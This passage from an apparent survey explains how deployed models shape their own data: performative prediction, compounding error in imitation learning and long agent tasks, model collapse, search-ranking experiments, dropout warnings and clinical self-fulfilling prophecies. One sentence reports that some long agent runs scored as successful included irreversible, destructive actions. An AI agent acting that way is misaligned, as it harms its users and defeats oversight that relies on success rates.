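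The bank must again know something about how applicants react. Podimata reports a result by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld for banks that don't know how costly it is for applicants to change their features. If the bank assumes a single cost and gets it wrong, no useful guarantee holds for all data. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead minimize the worst-case risk over a range of possible costs, much as robust optimization does for outside shifts.

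### Measuring the reaction itself

Knowing the reaction better lowers the limit of u/4, but the institution needs suitable data to learn about it. A deployed model without randomness obscures its own effect, so the lender that forecast x² could not tell whether debt, the forecast or both caused the defaults. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three circumstances in which the data do separate the two effects. All three require the institution to store each forecast with the features and the outcome, which was not done for the German records.

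One is randomness in the forecasts. Suppose the lender adds or subtracts 0.05 at random for applicants with x = 0.5, so half of them receive a forecast of 0.20 and half a forecast of 0.30. The three responses that fitted the old records now lead to different default rates:

| Response | Default rate after 0.20 | Default rate after 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9x² | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 0.4x² + 0.5q | 0.200 | 0.250 |
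| 0.9q | 0.180 | 0.270 |

Dividing the difference in default rates by 0.1 gives the effect of the forecast, which is 0, 0.5 or 0.9. With 10,000 applicants, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, small enough to distinguish the three. If the lender added or subtracted only 0.01, the standard error would be 0.42, and the lender would need 25 times as many applicants to reduce it to 0.08. Some institutions already randomize predictions for other reasons, such as privacy, and could use their existing data.

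Forecasts that take only a few values can also reveal the effect. In the school example with a cut-off of 70%, pupils just below the cut-off get support but are otherwise almost identical to those just above. Suppose 79% of those just below graduate, compared with 70% of those just above. If the chance of graduating would otherwise change smoothly with the features, the support raises it by about nine points. The school can apply this estimate to pupils far from the cut-off only if it assumes that the support works equally well for them.

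The correlation between predicted risk and actual dropout would be a misleading measure of the predictions' effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the two should be correlated in an effective early-warning system, even though the predictions reduce dropout. Pupils at high risk may still drop out more often than others after receiving help.

The third circumstance is that the deployed model is more complex than the direct effect of the features. Suppose debt, x, directly raises the default rate by 0.2x, and a forecast of x² raises it further by half the forecast's value. The default rate is then 0.2x + 0.5x². Because the direct effect is linear, any curvature must come from the forecast, so fitting a line plus a multiple of the forecast recovers both effects. If the forecast had been 0.3x, the default rate would be 0.35x, and no fit could separate the two effects. Mendler-Dünner and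 colleagues show that overparameterized models can make this separation possible, but it depends on the direct effect being simple, which records from a single model can't confirm.

Deploying several models also helps, because people with the same features then receive different forecasts. But if the bank uses one model this year and another next year, a change in interest rates could look like an effect of the forecast. Randomly assigning applicants to the two models over the same period avoids this. All these methods assume that each person reacts only to their own forecast and that the features stay the same.

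### Confidence intervals under feedback

An institution may also want to know how precisely it has estimated a model parameter, such as a tax rate or a credit cut-off. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) derive confidence intervals for repeated retraining with n records per round. They compare the parameters after t rounds with those the institution would have reached with unlimited data in every round. If the contraction condition εβ/γ < 1 and some regularity conditions hold, the difference is approximately normal for large n, with variance V_t/n.

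With a single parameter, their formula for V_t is equivalent to

V_t = v_t + g²·V_{t−1}.

Here v_t is the variance that the new sample would cause without feedback, and g is the slope of the retraining map G at the previous model. The second term arises because a sampling error in one round changes the deployed model, which changes the data for the next round.

In the forecast example, g is s, and v is 0.25 near the stable forecast of 0.5. After many rounds, V approaches 0.25/(1 − s²). The table gives the 95% interval for n = 10,000, and how often an interval that ignored feedback would contain the right value:

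| s | Correct 95% interval | Coverage if the forecaster ignores feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.010 | 95% |
| 0.6 or −0.6 | ±0.012 | 88% |
| 0.99 | ±0.069 | 22% |

The extra uncertainty from people's reactions is modest when they react moderately, but it makes up most of the total when retraining barely converges. An interval for the stable forecast must also allow for the remaining gap between the current forecast and the stable one.

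To calculate these intervals, the institution must know g, which depends on how people react. Li and colleagues estimate it by deploying other models alongside the current one, each with one parameter shifted slightly. For example, a firm might charge slightly different prices in different local markets. A model with 20 parameters needs 20 such deployments in each round, so the method suits simple policies better than neural networks. The theorem also holds only in the limit of large n, and Rodemann and colleagues note that an analysis for finite samples is still missing. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), a later work with the same main title, adds a central limit theorem for repeated gradient descent.

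Outcomes under a new model are often scarce, because loans take years to mature and many people don't answer surveys. Li and colleagues therefore adapt prediction-powered inference, which combines a small sample with known outcomes and a large one without. They fill in the missing outcomes with a separate model's predictions, then use the small sample to estimate and correct that model's average error. Suppose a lender estimates a group's current default rate from 1,000 known outcomes with a variance of 0.25. The standard error of their average is 0.016. If the separate model has a mean squared error of 0.09 and the sample without outcomes is very large, the standard error falls to at most 0.0095. The 1,000 outcomes must come from people who have already reacted to the current model, because older outcomes would give the separate model's error on the wrong distribution.

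## What happens when a model's outputs become its own inputs or training data?

A model's outputs can become its own later inputs or its successor's training data, even if nobody reacts to them. Errors can then build up within a single run or over several generations of models.

### One mistake in a hundred

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert, such as a human driver. The training data pair each recorded situation, called a state, with the action the expert took in it. From these data the model learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action for every state. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, fits the policy to the data by ordinary supervised learning.

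Suppose a cloned policy differs from the expert with probability η = 0.01 in each state the expert visits, and a run has T = 100 steps. If every mistake affected only its own step, there would be one bad step per run on average. But a car that drifts to the edge of the road gets a view that a good driver's recordings don't contain, so the policy has no basis for choosing an action there. In the worst case it is lost for the rest of the run, and a first mistake at step t spoils T − t + 1 steps. The first mistake happens at step t with probability at most η, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

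η(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ηT(T + 1)/2.

This is 50.5 in the example, but the exact number is lower, at 37, because the first mistake can happen only once. With η = 0.001, the policy loses 4.9 steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded the loss of a policy that imitates an expert. Suppose the policy errs at rate η on the states the expert visits, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. They proved that over T steps, the policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most ηT², which grows quadratically with T. For η = 0.01 and T = 100, this bound is 100, the largest total loss possible, so it guarantees nothing.

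Quadratic growth can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. The paper's formula fits a program that repeatedly copies a single bit, each time reading its own last copy. If 1% of copying steps flip the bit, a wrong bit stays wrong until another mistake flips it back, and about 29 of 100 copies are wrong on average. A test that supplied the correct previous bit each time would find one error in 100. The program's mistakes change its later inputs, so it causes its own covariate shift, as the drifting car does.

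In general, no learning method avoids a loss that grows quadratically with T. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues prove in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that with S states and n recorded runs, every method loses at least on the order of ST²/n in the worst case, and behaviour cloning achieves this rate. If the learner knows exactly how actions change the state, for instance from an accurate simulator, another method reduces T² to T^1.5. For T = 100, this is a tenfold improvement, up to constants.

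### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

An expert's recordings contain few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because the expert rarely makes any. Ross and colleagues designed the algorithm DAgger (dataset aggregation) to collect such examples. It first trains a policy on the expert's recordings. In each later round, the current policy controls the car, and the expert labels every state the car reached with the right action. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the earlier data and trains a new policy on all of it. At the end, it keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

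Suppose the final policy disagrees with the expert with probability η in the states that the policy visits. Let k be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert takes over just after step t instead of just before it, the expected total cost rises by at most k times the probability of disagreement at step t. Adding these increases over all T steps shows that the policy costs at most kηT more than the expert. With η = 0.01, T = 100 and k = 3, this bound is 3, while the quadratic bound is 100.

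The bound grows linearly with T only if the expert could quickly undo any mistake. A driver can correct a small drift within a few seconds, so k is small. If the car can fall off a cliff, k may be as large as T, and the bound is ηT² again. Rajaraman and colleagues find that querying the expert doesn't help in the worst case, because in their hardest examples a learner that goes off course never recovers.

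DAgger's guarantee also requires that some policy in the class have a small error on all the pooled states, that the training loss be strongly convex, and that the number of rounds be on the order of kT, up to logarithmic factors. The proof treats retraining on all past data as a no-regret learning algorithm, the same idea that later gave stable mixtures for performative prediction.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. More laps by the expert didn't improve behaviour cloning, because the laps were all very similar. DAgger added about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where each prediction affects only one part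 of the next input, the previous letter. DAgger raised the share of correct characters there from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### When plain imitation is enough

The bound ηT² treats η as fixed, but longer recordings also contain more labelled steps, which can lower η. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that behaviour cloning can then avoid error that grows quadratically with T if it uses logistic loss on the expert's actions.

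The argument is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state and the learner chooses among N such policies, one of which is the expert's. Consider a policy that departs from the expert at some point in more than a share ρ of runs. It matches all n recorded runs with probability at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−ρn). With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits all the recordings therefore departs from the expert in at most a share

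ln(N/δ)/n

of runs. For the 2⁴⁸⁰ networks with five ReLUs and 10,000 recorded runs, this is 3.4% with 95% confidence, whatever the length of the runs.

If a run either succeeds or fails, the policy fails at most 3.4 percentage points more often than the expert, however large T is. If each step can add 1 to the loss, the policy loses at most 3.4 more than the expert in a run of 100 steps, and this limit grows linearly with T. Both results require the same policy at every step. A separate policy for each step would give Nᵀ combinations and multiply the logarithm by T, so the limit on the loss would again grow quadratically. Rajaraman and colleagues allow separate policies, so their lower bound doesn't contradict this result.

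Actions must also be discrete, like chess moves or words, so that the policy can match them exactly. A learned steering angle is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with T, even in a system that dampens disturbances by itself. The proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart using the recordings. The expert's way of controlling one system would destabilize the other, so a policy that imitates the expert well makes at least one of them unstable.

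In one simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, taking no action led to smaller long-run errors than any learned policy. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, a method called action chunking, accumulated less error than those that chose one action at a time. The researchers also prove that behaviour cloning works if the expert keeps the system stable and the recordings cover a wide enough spread of states.

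### Approximating a system over time

Universal approximation has a similar limit for systems that change over time. Bishop (2022), in *Universal Time-Uniform Trajectory Approximation for Random Dynamical Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks*, distinguishes approximating a single step from approximating a whole trajectory. Suppose a network predicts the next state to within η wherever its own outputs lead, and the true system multiplies the distance between two states by at most L per step. If the network's outputs become its next inputs, its error after T steps is at most

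η(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

With η = 0.001, L = 1.1 and T = 100, this bound is about 138. A network with a one-step error of 7 × 10⁻⁷ would reduce it to 0.1, so a good enough network exists for any fixed T. But each additional 100 steps would require a one-step error about 14,000 times smaller to keep the bound at 0.1. With L = 0.9, the sum never exceeds 10, so the error stays below 0.01 for any T.

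Bishop's theorem for unlimited time requires errors to shrink eventually and on average. In one of his examples, the system picks one of two rules at random at each step. Each rule stretches distances by a factor of 10/9 in one direction and halves them in the other, but the two rules stretch different directions. After one step, the bound on the average distance between two trajectories is 10/9 of the initial distance. After two steps, it is about 0.9 of the initial distance, because half the time the second rule shrinks the direction the first one stretched.

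Whether errors fade depends on the system, so a larger network can't make up for a system that amplifies them. Bishop and Bonilla note that if errors do fade, a network that estimates hidden quantities can train on short sequences and still run indefinitely.

### Long texts and long tasks

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and add each token to their input. Suppose every step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake. It then completes T steps without error with probability pᵀ. This probability falls to ½ after about 69 steps if p = 0.99 and about 693 steps if p = 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible.

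However, their experiments show that accuracy per step isn't constant. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best one made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of runs.

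Accuracy also fell as the number of turns grew. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so wrong totals carried over from earlier turns can't explain the drop. To find the cause, they edited the models' earlier answers. With only correct answers in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. The more mistakes they inserted, the further it fell. They suspect this is because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

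Larger models were just as susceptible to their earlier mistakes, but models trained to reason before answering were not affected by them. These reasoning models could also handle much longer tasks. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432. Without intermediate reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps.

Studies of agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, also find that reliability falls on longer tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on following a hidden chain by inspecting each node to find the next. Seven always succeeded on two-hop chains, but none succeeded in more than a third of attempts on sixteen-hop chains. Across the study's long tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third.

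This evidence is weak for current systems, because the models include old and small ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Some of the paper's projections are also hard to follow. It gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects a 42% success rate over eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is only 2%. More usefully, the paper found that shortening the history made performance worse. Deleting old text removes past mistakes, but it also removes information the agent still needs.

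*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, therefore treats the assumption of independent errors as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed. It finds that runs tend to either go well or go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. This would make sense if most mistakes are easy to undo, like small values of k in imitation learning, but a few serious ones are hard to undo, like large values of k. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that the point at which agents break down also differs between domains.

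*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten open models as agents in 23,392 runs and found that they ranked differently on capability and reliability. The strongest models had the highest rates of sudden breakdown, which the paper attributes to their more ambitious strategies. Giving agents an additional memory made them less reliable on long tasks.

Success rates can also miss serious mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined runs of 20 to 200 steps in which people had marked the first mistake. Some runs that counted as successful included irreversible, destructive actions.

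### A distribution refitted to its own samples

A model's outputs can also affect later models by becoming their training data. In the simplest example, we draw n values from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood. The fitted mean is the sample average, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from it. We then draw n values from the fitted distribution, fit another one to them, and so on.

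A sample lies closer to its own average than to the true mean, so each fit underestimates the variance slightly. With n samples per generation, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n each time. If n = 100, 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original variance, or about 37%, remains after 100 generations. If n = 10,000, about 99% remains after the same number of generations.

Most chains of models end with less variance than this average, because a few chains with a large variance pull it up. Half of all chains end with less than about 13% of the original variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when fitting the variance would keep the expected variance at its original value, but half of the chains would still fall below about 36% of it. The mean also drifts, typically by 0.80 of the original standard deviation, so a chain ends up with a narrow distribution centered at a more or less random point.

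Rare cases can disappear. If 1% of texts are in a certain dialect, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing none in that dialect. A model that reproduces the frequencies in such a sample would never generate the dialect, and neither would any of its successors.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles and used it to generate a dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next generation of the model on that dataset, then repeated the process. When each new dataset replaced the old one, perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Given a passage about medieval church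 architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

### Keeping the real data

Developers usually keep their old data and add new material to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) shows that this can prevent collapse.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the first generation uses n real values and each later one adds n generated values to the pool. The values that generation i adds make up a share 1/i of its pool. Their average differs from the current mean by a sampling error e, so they shift the mean of the pool by e/i. The variances of these shifts add up to at most

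1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the variance of the first sampling error, however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same limit for linear regression. If each dataset replaces the last, by contrast, the error in their regression grows in proportion to the number of generations. Their experiments with small language models, molecules and images also showed that performance declined when they replaced the data and stayed roughly stable when they accumulated them.

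The table compares three ways of choosing the data in the Gaussian example after 100 generations, with n = 100:

| Data for each new fit | Expected variance | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 values from the latest model | 37% | 0.80 |
| All real and generated values so far | 98% | 0.13 |
| 90 values from the latest model and 10 new real ones | 95% | 0.22 |

Accumulating data gives the best result here, but its last fit uses 10,000 values, while the other two methods use only 100. It also controls random errors better than systematic ones. Suppose each model generates values that are too high by b on average. After 100 generations, the mean is off by 99b if each dataset replaces the last, but only by b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 4.2b, if the data accumulate. The error in the second case still grows without limit, though slowly.

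A steady supply of new real data bounds both kinds of error. If 90% of each dataset comes from the latest model, only 90% of that model's error carries over to the next one, so repeated retraining is again a contraction. The systematic error then levels off at 9b.

*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* (Bertrand et al., 2024) proves a more general result for models trained by maximum likelihood. Retraining is stable near the best model if the initial model is accurate enough and the share of real data is large enough. Even with a perfect initial model, this condition requires more than two real examples for each generated one. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, since the Gaussian example is stable with nine generated values for each real one.

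### How the outputs are chosen

Systematic errors often come from how a developer turns a model's probabilities into outputs. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) compares models that reproduce the rates in their training data with models that exaggerate them. Suppose 60% of the cooks in a set of photographs are women. A model labels new pictures in which the cook's face is hidden, and its labels make up half of each new training dataset. If it labels 60% of the cooks as women, the share of women in the data stays the same. If it always gives the most likely label, it labels all of them as women, and the share rises to 80%.

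In this example, the model's labels are 20 points above its training data but 40 points above the true share. In general, if a fraction a of each dataset comes from the model, the total error is 1/(1 − a) times the difference between the model's outputs and its training data. The factor is 2 for a = 0.5 and 10 for a = 0.9. Taori and Hashimoto prove a bound of this form. In their experiments with image classification and language generation, models whose outputs resembled samples from the training data were more stable.

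Developers can also check generated data before training on them. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, show that even an imperfect verifier can prevent collapse if it distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones well enough. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 30% contain errors that the verifier usually notices, and 10% contain errors that it can't detect. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers, 10% of those with noticeable errors and 90% of those with undetectable errors. If each new model reproduces the mix of accepted answers, the proportions change as follows:

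| Generation | Correct | Noticeable errors | Undetectable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| After one round | 81.8% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| After two rounds | 85.3% | 0.5% | 14.2% |
| After many rounds | 85.7% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

Filtering greatly improves the model at first, but accuracy levels off because the verifier accepts errors it cannot detect as often as correct answers. These errors become more common than they were at the start. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. Retraining on verified data brings early gains, but the estimate eventually moves towards the values the verifier treats as correct, so the gains can stop or reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

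Models that retrain on outputs people have selected also learn those people's preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) analyses models that retrain only on the outputs users picked from several alternatives. Under the paper's assumptions, the models eventually produce only outputs with the highest possible rating, so an image generator would lose every style that users like slightly less. Adding real data in each round preserves some of this variety.

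## How large are these effects in deployed systems?

Most of the reactions discussed so far come from formulas or simulations. To measure a real distribution map, an institution would have to deploy many models on the same population and record the data each one induces. Kehrenberg and colleagues say in their 2026 survey that they know of no study that has done this. The measured map would cover only the models the institution tried, and these probably don't include the stable or the optimal one. It would also apply to only one type of model, because the weights of a linear score have no counterpart in a neural network. Deploying models on people just to see how they react can be expensive or unethical.

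Researchers therefore usually add an invented reaction to real records, as in the credit-scoring simulation, or use records that contain no predictions, as in the German job-seeker study. The available field studies measure only how much one change to a deployed system affects one outcome.

### Clicks on search results

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure for this in 2022, called performative power. Suppose a platform currently takes action a₀, such as showing search results in a certain order, and could take any other action a from a set A. Let z_a(u) be the outcome for user or query u under action a. Performative power is

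P = max over a in A of the average over u of E|z_a(u) − z_a₀(u)|,

the largest average change in outcomes that the platform could cause. If the outcome is whether someone clicks a certain link, P lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if the order of results never affects clicks. Like the sensitivity ε, it describes how far a platform can move the data, but it doesn't divide by the size of the change in the model.

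Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect for web search without access to the search engine. They wrote a browser extension that hides each results page for about 40 milliseconds while it makes any changes. For every new query, the extension chose at random between the original page and several altered versions. Some versions swapped two results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. The 85 participants used it in their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024, which produced 45,625 usable clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

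Moving Google's first result down one place cut its share of clicks by 19 percentage points, from 43% to 24%, which is a 44% drop in its clicks. Moving it down two places cut its share by 27 points. On pages with a shopping box, a lower place and added boxes and advertisements together reduced the first result's clicks by 66%, but such pages made up only 3.2% of the data.

The 27 points are a lower bound on performative power over clicks on the first result, because the experiment tried only mild rearrangements and a platform could make larger ones. Averaging also hides some of the effect. A query where the change gains a click cancels one where it loses a click, but performative power counts both.

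In every order the researchers tested, the result shown first received the most clicks on average. If a search engine treated clicks as a sign of relevance, its own data would therefore support whichever of these orders it used, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all of them as close to performatively stable. Google's order still seems to be the best, though a search engine could learn this only by trying the others. Google's first result got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when the extension moved them there.

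The experiment grew out of a competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping-comparison sites and displaying its own service in prominent boxes, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use their estimates to calculate how such changes could affect a rival's traffic. Suppose 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and the new arrangement removes 53% of these clicks. The site would then lose 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of its visitors.

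The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the exact numbers may not hold for all users. But the Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain for a move of two places. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions. If a search engine showed worse results first for months, its users might learn to scroll further down.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that predicted which pupils in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time. It gave each pupil an estimated probability of graduating and a label of low, moderate or high risk. Schools were supposed to help high-risk pupils first, so that more of them would graduate on time than predicted.

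Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system on about 215,000 pupils. It ranked them well by risk, as nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. These differences don't show whether the labels affected graduation.

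To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of a cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. For most pupils, the system gave the high-risk label if the estimated probability was below about 0.755 and the low-risk label if it was above about 0.815. The comparison used pupils within 0.01 of a cut-off, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year:

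| Change of label | Effect on graduation | 95% interval | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with the labels having had no effect. The study would have needed about four times as many pupils near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points.

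Later accounts have made more definite claims, both for and against an effect. *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (The Markup, April 2023) reported, based on prepublication findings, that the system had no effect on high-risk pupils. Farina and Perdomo cite the 2025 conference version of the study (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues) as empirical evidence that the chance of graduation jumps at the cut-off. The estimates in the 2023 version support neither claim, because they show a probable benefit of uncertain size.

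The effect may be small partly because schools often did not act on the label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no binding instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what help pupils received. The study therefore measures the effect of a label, and the effect might be larger in a school that reliably followed the label with tutoring.

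Randomized trials of similar systems have also found little effect. In a trial that began in 2014, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted an early-warning system. After a year, slightly fewer pupils were chronically absent in these schools than in the others, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Perdomo and colleagues note that these trials were too short to measure graduation.

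The Wisconsin scores were also far too pessimistic. White pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. The warnings probably didn't cause most of this 45-point gap, because it is much larger than any effect the comparison at the cut-off supports.

The state retrained its models every year, but on old cohorts, because it takes years to find out who graduates. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Scores became available in 2013–14, so three of these five cohorts had already received labels, and the training data included any effect of the labels. A reaction to the labels can therefore take five years or more to affect a new model, even with annual retraining.

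### When good accuracy is a bad sign

Hospitals also monitor how well their models predict after deployment, but better predictions can mean that patients are doing worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2023) proves this mathematically but does not show it happening at a particular hospital.

Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain cancer. Two years later, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours are alive, and 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumours. A model learns these rates, and doctors stop giving radiotherapy to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%, to spare them seemingly pointless side effects. But fast-growing tumours respond especially well to radiation, and without it only 10 of 100 patients with these tumours survive for two years.

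A common measure of a medical model is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. The table compares this decision with the opposite one, in which doctors respond to a poor forecast with extra care that raises survival to 65 in 100:

| What doctors do for patients with a poor forecast | Survivors per 100 of them | AUC |
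|---|---|---|
| The same as before the model | 40 | 0.65 |
| Withhold radiotherapy | 10 | 0.81 |
| Give extra care | 65 | 0.53 |

Withholding treatment makes the two groups more different, which improves the model's ranking of patients, while extra care makes the groups more alike and worsens the ranking. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would therefore keep it when it harms patients and withdraw it when it helps them.

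Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, since the model forecasts 40% survival and only 10% of patients survive. But if the hospital responded by retraining the model, the new forecast would be 10%, and it would stay correct for as long as doctors withheld the treatment. The retrained model is stable, and its accuracy seems to justify withholding the treatment, even though doing so causes the deaths.

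Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that good calibration both before and after deployment is no reason for confidence in a model. If 40% of patients with a forecast of 0.40 survived before deployment and 40% survive after it, decisions based on the forecast have not changed their survival rate. The researchers call such a model useless for treatment decisions, which goes a little too far because it could still spare patients a treatment that doesn't help them.

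Retraining can also undo a success. In the example with extra care, a retrained model forecasts 65% survival for fast-growing tumours, close to the 70% for slow-growing ones. Doctors may then stop the extra care because these patients no longer seem at high risk. In 2023 Vaid and colleagues used data from about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate retraining after successful use. They set a mortality model to flag 90% of the patients who would die. After a single retraining, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%, depending on how well the simulated treatment worked and how often doctors followed the model.

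A hospital can avoid both mistakes by measuring survival directly. It could randomly choose which wards see the forecasts and compare how many patients survive in each group.

### Correcting the patrol records

The evidence on runaway patrols is theory and simulation too. In the urn model of Ensign and colleagues, the number of balls added for an area depends on how often officers go there and how often a visit finds crime (10% of the time in A, 11% in B). Patrols increasingly concentrate in B because an area with more visits also gains balls faster.

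Their correction removes the influence of the number of visits. When officers discover an incident, the system adds a ball only with a probability equal to the other area's current share of patrols. Suppose B receives 90% of patrols. The expected number of balls added per day is then

0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.0090 for A, and
0.9 × 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.0099 for B.

The ratio is 10 to 11, the same as the ratio of the crime rates. It would be the same for any other split of patrols, because both lines contain the product of the two shares. So in the long run, A receives 47.6% of patrols, which is its share of crime.

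A drawback of the correction is that the system ignores many incidents, in this example nine out of ten that officers discover in B. The correction also accounts only for how often officers visit an area. If they recorded offences in B that they would overlook in A, the system would still send too many patrols to B. And if patrols deter crime, there is no fixed crime rate for the system to learn.

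### Telling the model's influence from other drift

An institution that notices a change in its data may not know whether its model is the cause. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) suggest testing this by deliberately varying the predictions. Their method temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. For example, a bank might predict repayment for every applicant with an above-average income and default for everyone else, then swap the two predictions after every 1,000 applicants.

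The method compares the first and last cases of each period to test whether cases of a given class become more common when they receive correct predictions than when they receive wrong ones. Suppose that people who get a loan encourage others like them to apply. High-income applicants then become more common while the bank predicts that they will repay, and less common after it swaps its predictions. A recession might also change the mix of applicants, but that change wouldn't reverse direction every time the bank swapped its predictions.

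In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, this method usually detected strong reactions and often missed weak ones. It raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs with no reaction. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they had set the test to a significance level of 1%. They had no data with real reactions, but they also tested the method on three real datasets to which they added simulated ones. It worked well on the loan and water-quality data, but failed completely on credit-card transactions, of which only 0.17% were fraudulent.

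Two of their results are useful for monitoring deployed models. A standard detector that tracks the error rate missed every simulated reaction, because self-fulfilling predictions can make a model more accurate. Their method did worse when a real model made some of the predictions, especially if that model quickly brought the data to a stable state, where the data stop changing even though the model still influences them.

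The method looks for changes that build up within a period, so it would probably miss an effect that is the same from the first case to the last, such as the extra help a pupil gets as soon as they are labelled. It also requires the institution to make some predictions it knows are wrong, which a hospital could hardly justify.

### Is the reaction weak enough for the theory?

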